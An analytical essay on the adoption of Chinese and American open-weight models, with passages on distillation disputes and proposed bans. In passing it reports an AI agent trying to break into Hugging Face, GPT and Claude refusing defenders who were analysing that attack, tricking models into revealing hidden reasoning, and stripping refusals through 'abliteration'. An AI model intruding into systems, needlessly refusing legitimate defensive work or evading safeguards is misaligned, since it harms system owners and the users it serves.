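The share of new derivatives with a Chinese parent model also rose, from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026. Alibaba's Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese lead in both derivatives and downloads. It alone had 69 per cent of new derivatives, so if both shares have the same base, all the other Chinese developers together account for about 1 per cent. Qwen also had 942 million of the 1.15 billion downloads of Chinese models, or 82 per cent.

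Lambert and Brand's third measure is token share on OpenRouter. Among open models there, the Chinese share rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. OpenRouter gave them only the ten most used open models each month, so a developer whose customers are spread over many models can disappear from the data. Llama fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to "zero" by August, which may only mean it had left the top ten. Shares also change fast. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and a month later it had 27.2 per cent.

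That percentage excludes closed models. *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* (Shah, 2025) takes its headline figure from a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that included them. The "global usage" in the title covers only use of OpenRouter, a service popular with developers who like to switch between models.

Lambert and Brand defend their download counts by saying that the counts correlate strongly with all the usage data they have. That defense is fair for comparing countries, but much less so for comparing companies. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led in usage on OpenRouter in January, while Qwen and Llama had the most downloads.

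### Which models people download

Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of the downloads in the study. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the tracked models from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. DeepSeek led among models with more than 250 billion parameters, with 47 per cent of downloads. In January, Lambert wrote that adoption of Kimi and other newcomers looked "like a rounding error".

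The study's appendix lists the ten most downloaded models of each size on 23 May 2026:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Country | Downloads | Qwen models in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million | 4 |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | China | 206.8 million | 7 |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | US | 152.4 million | 4 |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | US | 68.3 million | 4 |
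| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | US | 21.6 million | 3 |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | US | 37.8 million | 4 |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8 million | 1 |

An American model comes first in four of the seven classes, even though Chinese models lead in the regional totals. Two of those four are Llama models from 2024 that Meta no longer updates. Alibaba's strength is having several popular models at nearly every size, especially the sizes that people and scripts download most.

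### Allowing for size and age

A small model almost always collects more downloads than a giant one, because it is cheaper to run and software developers often load it in automated tests. Lambert and Brand therefore devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model with others of its size at the same age. They check downloads 7, 14, 30, 60, 90, 180 and 365 days after release. For a model *m* in size class *b* at age *t*,

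RAM(*m*, *t*) = *D*(*m*, *t*) ÷ *C*₁₀(*b*, *t*)

where *D* is the model's downloads so far and *C*₁₀ is the tenth-highest count that models in the class's reference group had reached at that age. They chose tenth place because one runaway success can pull an average up about tenfold.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, released in February 2026, had 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-place model in its size class had 500,000, so Qwen3.5-4B's RAM was 4.8. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had slightly more downloads at the same age, 2.7 million, but its RAM was 13.1 because the tenth-place model among those with 100 to 250 billion parameters had only about 206,000.

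| Model | Developer | Downloads at 30 days | RAM at 30 days | Latest RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI, US | 2.7 million | 13.1 | 20.3 (180 days) |
| Nemotron 3 Super | Nvidia, US | 3.1 million | 14.9 | 11.0 (60 days) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Alibaba, China | 1.5 million | 7.3 | 6.7 (60 days) |
| GLM-5 | Z.ai, China | 4.4 million | 20.2 | 7.4 (90 days) |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, China | 1.4 million | 6.4 | 9.6 (90 days) |
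| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot, China | 385,000 | 1.8 | 1.3 (180 days) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek, China | 114,000 | 0.5 | 0.6 (90 days) |

These figures are the study's best evidence against a simple story of Chinese dominance. The two American models were downloaded much faster than is usual for models of their size, and each had about twice the 30-day downloads of the Qwen model in the same class. Kimi's downloads were also no longer negligible. K2.5 had 10.4 million after 90 days, compared with 1.1 million for K2 Thinking.

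RAM favors recent models. The reference group for the 100-to-250-billion class includes several Mistral models from 2024, when far fewer people were downloading models, and total downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026. A new release therefore has many more potential downloaders than the models that set its target had. This bias matters less when comparing gpt-oss-120b with Qwen3.5-122B, since the Qwen model is newer.

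A low score can also rise later. DeepSeek V3.2 had 648,000 downloads at 90 days. By 23 May, when it was still less than 180 days old, it had 16 million. Companies may have adopted it late, or someone's servers may have begun downloading it repeatedly, and the count would look the same in either case.

The table also suggests that quality is only part of why people choose Chinese models. In January Lambert named it as the main reason, since Chinese models had been the smartest open ones on most benchmarks for over a year. Lambert and Brand add that a small lead in quality can turn into a large lead in adoption because most people pick the best. That may be true for someone choosing a very large model, though DeepSeek V3.2 had a slow start despite its maker's reputation. Quality can't explain much of Qwen's total, which comes from small models that nobody ranks among the smartest. Alibaba's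 range of sizes and frequent releases probably explain more. Hugging Face's spring survey of its platform (2026) cites research that puts the average period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks, which gives a clear advantage to developers that release often.

### What a download is worth

Automatic requests are the most serious problem with download counts. vLLM, a popular program for running language models, fetches Meta's old OPT-125M as part of its routine testing, though hardly anyone uses that model now. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Economies of Open Intelligence* to explain why they cleaned their data so heavily. Several of them work at Hugging Face, and they had its internal download records. They counted at most one download per user per day, and they ignored downloads of models more than a year old when measuring recent popularity.

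Their results cover 851,000 models of every kind, including image generators. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads and American developers 15.8 per cent. They agree with Lambert and Brand about who was ahead, and roughly about when, but they found a lead of only 1.3 percentage points.

| Source | What it covers | China | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model, repeat downloads removed, year to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
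| Public figures from the same project | Popular new models, 2025 | 44.2% | 27.9% |
| Hugging Face | Year to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models, cumulative to March 2026 | 56% | 36% |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, and the American figure in the third row comes from daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*. The percentages in the last row follow from the regional totals.

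Part of the difference comes from how downloads are classified. Longpre and colleagues put 33.8 per cent of downloads under unaffiliated individuals and 23.8 per cent under international or online groups. Many of these individuals and groups repackage other developers' models. One such group, lmstudio-community, had 16.4 per cent of downloads, more than all American developers combined. Downloads of its copies of Qwen models don't count towards China's 17.1 per cent.

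Repeat downloads probably explain much of the rest. The project's public dashboard uses Hugging Face's ordinary counts, which include repeat downloads, and shows China leading by 16 points instead of one. The two sets of figures may also differ in period and in how they credit repackaged models. In the cleaned data, DeepSeek has 9.6 per cent and Qwen 4.6 per cent, the reverse of their order in the raw counts. Much of Qwen's enormous raw total seems to come from machines that repeatedly request the same small files.

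Download counts can also understate use. A company or cloud provider can download a model once and run it on its own servers for millions of customers. Some users get their models from other sites, such as the Chinese platform ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these problems but believe the broad trends hold. They seem to be right about which country leads, because four counts built in different ways agree. But the size of the lead depends so much on method that a figure such as 428 million downloads should carry little weight in an argument about policy.

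OpenRouter avoids some of these problems because it measures text that models actually process. Longpre and colleagues examined it but decided against using it because they found its users and choice of models too narrow, and its figures skewed towards models that developers can't easily reach elsewhere.

### Later figures

In August 2026 Lambert's team put the download and derivative counts for American and Chinese models on a public dashboard that updates daily. Interconnects' *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard* also describes a companion site that covers 792 hand-picked models and shows their downloads alongside RAM, OpenRouter use and test scores.

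Other counts from the same month pointed to an even larger Qwen lead. Between January and July, Hugging Face recorded about 2.045 billion downloads of Qwen models, 418 million of Google's and 227 million of Meta's, according to eWeek's *Alibaba’s Qwen Passes 3 Billion Downloads, Ahead of Meta and Google*. The Qwen figure is more than twice the lifetime total that Lambert and Brand gave in March, so the two counts almost certainly don't cover the same set of models. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads. Fortune (2026) reported this as a six-month total and compared it with the Google and Meta figures, but Alibaba's number covers several platforms, while the other two cover only Hugging Face.

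Counts of derivatives vary just as widely. In March Hugging Face found more than 113,000 models in the Qwen family, or more than 200,000 including everything tagged with the name. Alibaba claimed over 300,000 in August. Hugging Face's autumn survey found more than 170,000, according to the Chinese news report *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (凤凰网, 2026). On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed 34.25 trillion of 69 trillion tokens in the week of 3 to 9 August, just under half, according to Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen Surpasses 3 Billion Downloads Globally*.

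### Why Chinese laboratories release their weights

Around the start of May 2026, Lambert travelled to China with a group of American and British writers and researchers. He asked people at Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, Xiaomi, Meituan and other companies why Chinese companies give away models that cost so much to train. He gives his account in Interconnects' *Notes from inside China's AI labs*.

Lambert heard mostly practical answers and concluded that there was "no master plan." When a company releases its general-purpose model, outside developers find faults and send feedback, and the company can still keep specially trained versions for its own products. Many firms also want to own the technology they depend on. Meituan, a delivery company, builds its own language models, whereas Lambert thinks an American equivalent would buy a service.

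China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* quotes a Moonshot researcher who says more bluntly that without open source "no-one knows who we are". This fits the exception Lambert describes. ByteDance is the only leading Chinese laboratory that keeps its best models closed, and it has little need for the attention because its chatbot, Doubao, is the most popular in China. Alibaba fits less neatly because it was famous long before Qwen, but it sells cloud computing and may gain when more people want to run models.

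Lambert's other observations are more about how these laboratories keep up. Students do a large share of the core work. Interconnected, a newsletter by another member of the group, describes internships of one or two years with full access to data and computing power, in teams whose average age is in the mid-twenties. Leading American laboratories mostly don't offer such internships. Lambert thought the young researchers at Chinese laboratories were more willing than Americans to do dull work that improves the final model, and less inclined to fight for their own ideas.

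Everyone Lambert met wanted more Nvidia chips. They spoke well of Huawei's chips for running finished models but preferred Nvidia's for training. Scarce chips may make open release easier to accept, because a company that can't serve many customers loses less revenue when others run its model, though this is an inference and Lambert doesn't report hearing it. He had also wondered whether Chinese laboratories bought training environments, the simulated tasks on which American companies reportedly spend more than $10 million apiece. The laboratories told him that Chinese suppliers' quality was poor and that they usually built their own.

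Some analysts see more planning behind China's move to open models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, Luong (2026) writes that the country has "opted to go all in" on open AI, and describes a loop in which adoption leads to better models and then to more adoption. Such a loop could arise without planning, and the timing suggests that companies were imitating DeepSeek at least as much as following government instructions. Baidu released nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 but more than 100 models and other repositories in 2025, after the R1 model had made DeepSeek world-famous. The government may also have encouraged this shift, though, and dates alone can't separate the two causes. Lambert heard many mentions of official help but couldn't tell how much there was.

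A visit like this is good evidence of how researchers work and talk about their work. For instance, nearly all the developers Lambert met used Anthropic's Claude to write code, although it is officially unavailable in China, and they had little reason to invent that. The visit is much weaker evidence about the government or the motives of owners. China Chatbot warns that the hosts were trying hard to impress, that the visitors met only a few people at each company, and that conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. A source quoted in *The Beijing News* called the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models abroad. China Chatbot also reports hearing people in policy and communications, outside the research teams, describe open source in terms close to the official line, as a benefit to poorer countries.

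Lambert first attributed the researchers' reluctance to discuss the social effects of AI to humility, but within days he decided that it also came from a system that discourages such debates. In a comment on the essay, a reader who said he worked at one of the laboratories disputed its picture of mutual respect, writing that the rivalry between them was real and that people had probably hidden it from a visitor. Lambert had also asked the companies directly why they release their best models, but he still found it hard to connect their wish to own their technology with their evident wish to help everyone else use it.

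## Kimi K3 and the dispute over restricting Chinese models, July to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, Lambert expected the gap between the best American and Chinese models to widen, because each new generation cost more to train and American companies had far more money. He also didn't expect anyone to release an open-weight model that year in the class of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skill. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights on 27 July.

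Lambert responded within days in Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, written on the assumption that Moonshot would keep its promise. He called K3 clearly the strongest open model ever released and cut his estimate of the gap from "the debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five. Only Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol Max scored higher on Artificial Analysis's index, and both cost more to use. K3 came second on Vals AI's general index and first in a ranking for front-end web code. Lambert ranked Moonshot third among the world's AI laboratories, four places above Google DeepMind.

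Early use of the model roughly supported him. Brand, who works at the AI company Prime Intellect, bought Moonshot's $200 subscription and described the results on a podcast the following week. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand put K3 at about the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5 for Brand's programming, one or two versions behind OpenAI's newest model. K3 wrote simpler, more readable code than OpenAI's Codex but missed unusual cases that Codex caught. It was also slow because Moonshot's servers couldn't keep up with demand.

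Lambert had several explanations for why the gap had shrunk instead of growing, but no way to test them. Catching up is cheaper than inventing the next method, and Chinese researchers are paid less. Moonshot had fewer customers to serve for most of the year, so it could use more of its chips for training. Lambert also thought Chinese laboratories had gained a lot of computing power by getting around export controls, for instance by using chips in Malaysia. Moonshot reported that K3's design and training used computing power about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2's.

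By the summer, some of what Lambert had learned in China was also out of date. In the spring, his hosts had told him that they mostly built their own training environments. By July he was hearing of new Chinese suppliers and of laboratories that wanted to buy from them, and Brand said he "would put error bars" on what the hosts had told them. Lambert had also found no master plan behind the open releases. But in the week of K3's launch, Xi Jinping publicly committed China's AI industry to open source, which to Lambert's knowledge no senior leader had done before. There was now a national policy, though it came years after the companies had started releasing open models. Alibaba, which had usually kept its largest models closed, then promised open weights for a Qwen model with 2.4 trillion parameters.

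### How to count the months

Lambert explained the calculation in December in *Podcast #21* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which discussed a new American model. He takes a general index of ability, such as Artificial Analysis's or the research group Epoch AI's, and plots the best closed-model score at each date. He then finds the closed model that the open one has just surpassed and counts the months since that closed model's release.

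The measured lag between open and closed models depends on the method. Suppose, as an invented example, that the best closed score was 36 in April and rose to 44 in August, and an open model scores 38 in December. The lag is eight months if counted from April, the date of the closed model it has surpassed, and four months if counted from August, when a closed model first scored at least 38. A straight line between the two closed scores would cross 38 in May, which gives seven months. People who disagree about whether the lag is four or eight months may therefore differ only in how they measure it. Lambert's July figure was a rough judgement, not the result of a calculation like this.

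The choice of test matters at least as much. Brand complained that after every open release, one side produces benchmarks that put the model at the frontier and the other produces benchmarks that put it a year behind. He admitted to doing this himself. Lambert attributes the disagreement to differences in what the tests measure. Some measure programming by agents, which most paying customers currently want, while others measure a wide range of less common tasks, where he thinks Claude and GPT are most valuable. Chinese laboratories have concentrated on the first kind.

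Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October, scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index but about 20 points below it on Terminal-Bench Science. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, Lambert (2026) found users divided about the model and suggested that Moonshot had slightly overdone the reinforcement learning.

The measured gap between closed and open models also depends on which dates are compared. Lambert had noted in 2025 that closed companies hold back finished models, and Moonshot now delays too. It planned to sell access to K3 for 11 days, and to K3.1 Pro for about two weeks, before publishing the weights. K3 is so large that loading it takes a whole server of Nvidia's newest chips, and Lambert thought it might be another month before outsiders could train their own versions at scale.

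A gap of three to five months is shorter than the six to ten months the UK AI Security Institute gave for 2025, but the institute's figure was apparently about cyber skills, so the two don't establish a trend. In September Lambert discussed the gap with Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads the Insights team at Epoch AI. In his introduction to *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert stresses how uncertain both men were about where AI was heading. The evidence supports an estimate about as precise as a range of months on a named test.

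### How much Chinese laboratories owe to distillation

American companies had a different explanation for the small gap, accusing Chinese laboratories of training on the outputs of Claude and GPT in breach of the terms of service. Anthropic led the campaign with blog posts and letters to members of Congress. Anthropic and OpenAI continued to make the accusation, in *Distillation defenses* in October and *Combatting adversarial distillation* in November, respectively.

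Nobody in the dispute denies that distillation happens, but they disagree about how much it helps. Lambert described the usual method as tricking Claude or GPT into revealing its reasoning, which Anthropic and OpenAI normally hide. A laboratory can then train its own model on the reasoning and tool calls. Brand added that this is why some Chinese models say they are Claude.

Lambert thinks training on another model's outputs helps less each year. Laboratories use worked examples early in post-training, but they now get most of the improvement from the next stage, large-scale reinforcement learning. He also pointed to published research in which the strongest model often isn't the best teacher. He said one of the best open sets of reasoning examples still came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model, and many people had tried newer models without producing a better set. Brand argued that if copying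 outputs were enough, any laboratory could catch up with K3 by copying K3.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued the opposite that same week. According to Lambert, Thompson thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a Chinese laboratory can have Claude or GPT grade its model's attempts. Instead of a crackdown, Thompson wanted the United States to stop companies from forbidding distillation in their terms of service, so that American laboratories could do it too.

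Lambert replied that the grading would be "insanely expensive" and too slow. He said that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, had used roughly 20 to 40 million attempts in one final training run, but he didn't give a price per grade. At 50 cents each, the grades would cost $10 million to $20 million, which is a lot but not obviously unaffordable, and a laboratory could reduce the bill by grading only a sample. His point about speed seems stronger, because training has to wait for the grades and a laboratory can instead run its own smaller grader next to the training chips.

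K3's high scores don't show what Moonshot trained it on, so they can't settle how much distillation contributed. Lambert conceded that examples from Claude or GPT could gain a Chinese laboratory "a few months on a specific domain." If the whole gap is only three to five months, a few months gained in programming would be a large part of the reason it is so small. He is probably right that distillation can't explain how Moonshot built K3, but it could still partly explain K3's ranking.

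The dispute over policy was angrier. Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, called Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, an attempt to have the government protect its business, because Anthropic would gain if Washington banned the rivals it had accused. He complained that the company had shared very little technical evidence, and argued that if its technology was as powerful as it claimed, it should be able to secure its own service. That doesn't follow, because a company can build a very capable model and still fail to spot customers who use false names. Lambert himself describes in the same essay how easily people get around the protections on closed models.

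### The case for and against a ban

In that essay, published on 12 July, four days before K3, Lambert predicted that within six months the government would probably ban or indefinitely delay any open model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the Chinese GLM-5.2. He had some reason to worry, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Lambert also thought that open models, unlike these closed ones, had no comparably powerful company to lobby for them.

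His main argument against a ban is that it would keep K3 from law-abiding Americans without stopping attackers. An attacker in another country, or one who ignores the law, could still download K3, while American companies that obeyed the ban could not use the model to test or repair their own systems. Researchers would also lose the models that much of their work depends on, and American businesses would lose the ones they run and fine-tune.

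Brand cited a recent case at Hugging Face, which had just reported that an AI agent had tried to break into its systems. When its staff asked GPT and Claude to help analyse the attack, the safeguards on both models blocked the request, so they used GLM, a less capable Chinese model that had no such guardrails. The case shows how a ban on Chinese models could hurt defenders. It also supports a different remedy, in which OpenAI and Anthropic give vetted defenders versions of their models with fewer restrictions. If they did that reliably, a ban would do less damage.

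The argument works best against rules that bind only American users. It is weak against measures that slow the training of Chinese models, such as chip controls, because those would also limit what attackers can get. Lambert accepted that a global agreement could limit open models, but he thought the world was nowhere near one.

The security case for restrictions starts with the fact that nobody can recall published weights. A company can cut off a customer who uses its closed model for hacking, but it can't do anything about a copy on someone else's server. Users can also remove a model's tendency to refuse, which is called "abliteration", and by October at least two companies were selling access to models altered in this way. Lambert agreed in part, writing that an open model alone at the frontier would pose "serious risks" and that it was much safer for closed models to arrive several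 months earlier, so that defenders had time to prepare. That makes a shrinking gap less welcome than the rest of his essay suggests, because defenders might have three months instead of nine to find and fix the same flaws.

In July he still thought that openly releasing the weights of Mythos itself would have done relatively little harm. On 25 October, after a run of security incidents, he and Brand asked on their podcast, "Were we wrong about the risks of open-weight models and cybersecurity?" They said they wanted to learn more about the security industry, whose experts were discussing the events very differently from AI experts.

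Later evidence partly supported both sides. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used cheap open models and illicitly resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. Open models were therefore part of the problem, as Lambert's critics had warned, but an American ban would not have stopped these attackers from using them.

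Lambert has interests on both sides of the dispute. His non-profit depends on an ample supply of open models, but Arcee, which he has reportedly advised, might gain customers if the US government barred its Chinese rivals.

### What governments did

By early December, the American measures in force were much narrower than the ban Lambert feared, and several broader measures had stalled or were still only proposals.

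| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Dated 24 July, published 20 October | Purchase and use by federal civilian agencies |
| Entity List, Zhipu (GLM) | In force | The company's access to American technology |
| Entity List, DeepSeek and over 100 other firms | Approved in 2025, held back as of June 2026 | The same |
| Liability for American companies that host Chinese models | Considered by the White House | Security failures in hosted models |
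| Chinese export controls | Draft of 16 October | 23 AI technologies |

The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they had. The order is based on a 2018 law on security risks in federal purchasing and also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes it. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

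The phrase about other companies' products could matter more than the rest of the order. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, pointed out that Nvidia has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models to make its Nemotron models. They thought the text left unclear whether "developed using" includes training on DeepSeek's outputs. If it does, the order could exclude Nemotron, an American model, from American agencies.

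The Entity List is the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. Aaj TV's *US delays blacklisting DeepSeek, over 100 Chinese firms* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list in 2025, but the administration held off to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. A listing mainly makes it harder for a Chinese company to obtain American technology, though it may also frighten off cautious customers. Axios, which Lambert quotes, said a listing would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models without a licence, but Zhipu's case suggests otherwise. Although Zhipu was already on the list, Lambert kept meeting people in San Francisco who used its GLM-5.2 model for programming, and Hugging Face used GLM to investigate the attack against it.

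Axios also reported that officials had considered issuing a warning about Chinese laboratories and rules based on the Commerce Department's powers over supply chains. Lambert worried most that this kind of indirect pressure, which he and Brand called a "shadow ban", would make companies give up Chinese models for fear of punishment, without a clear rule to obey or challenge. Such a ban would be hard to detect, since many American companies had avoided Chinese models by choice since at least 2025.

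China moved towards its own controls with a commerce ministry draft that would require companies to get approval before exporting certain AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases and offers simpler licensing for future releases. Brand and Lambert found the alarm about the draft overblown for that reason. They also relayed another interpretation, that Beijing mostly wanted to stop foreign buyers from acquiring Chinese start-ups, as Meta tried to do with Manus. Still, the draft would give the government a legal means of stopping open releases if it changed its mind.

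Lambert's forecast runs until 12 January 2027, so it could still come true. His description of the likely first step has so far been more accurate than his headline. He wrote that early action would probably affect only Chinese models and government use, and the Homeland Security order, signed 12 days later, was limited in that way.

### American open models in the autumn

Lambert's preferred solution was for an American company to release an open model as capable as the Chinese ones, so that Washington would stop treating open models as a Chinese problem. In July he guessed that by late November he and Brand would add an American developer to their top group of open-model labs, most likely Nvidia, Thinking Machines or Reflection.

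All three released something. Reflection announced Beam, its long-awaited open model, on 5 October. Beam has 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token, and an Apache 2.0 licence. Brand and Lambert called it the strongest American open model with a permissive licence and were impressed by how few tokens it needed to answer, though it wasn't the smartest open model. Thinking Machines followed in November with Inkling 2 Small, which scored at about the level of GLM-5.3, by then an older Chinese model.

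Nvidia remained the steadiest American developer. Its 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super came with most of its training data, which few companies publish, and it announced Nemotron 4 Super on 1 December. Between the two, Nvidia announced on 12 November that Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive, and its board reinstated him on 23 November. *Podcast #21* calls the episode a "blip".

Amazon, which Lambert hadn't named, released the model that came closest to the leading Chinese ones, Ergo, on 1 December. The company had closed its AGI laboratory in July, and Brand had assumed its own line of models was dead. Ergo has about a trillion parameters, and Hindustan Times' *Amazon unveils its own open-weight AI model Ergo, faster chip* (2026) describes it as a low-cost rival to Chinese models for long, multi-step tasks. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open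 weights* (2026) reports that Ergo completed 65 per cent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two other coding tests.

As Lambert recalled, Ergo scored about 38 on the latest version of Artificial Analysis's index, the much larger K3.1 Pro scored in the low 40s, and GLM-5.3 perhaps in the low 30s. He put Ergo about six months behind the closed frontier, compared with four to six months for Chinese models and eight to nine for earlier American open models. By his estimates, Amazon had reduced the lag of American open models to the upper end of the Chinese range, while Chinese models were no closer to the frontier than he had thought in July.

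Ergo is less open than the models Lambert asked for in his ATOM proposal. Amazon released it with an acceptable-use policy and a licence that requires some users to share revenue, a requirement that Brand said was becoming more common. Kimi K2's licence only required the model's largest commercial users to display its name. Lambert said he needed to ask the laboratories whether revenue sharing was working for them, because that could affect whether companies keep releasing models like Ergo. Amazon has another reason to keep releasing open models, since it also sells chips and cloud services.
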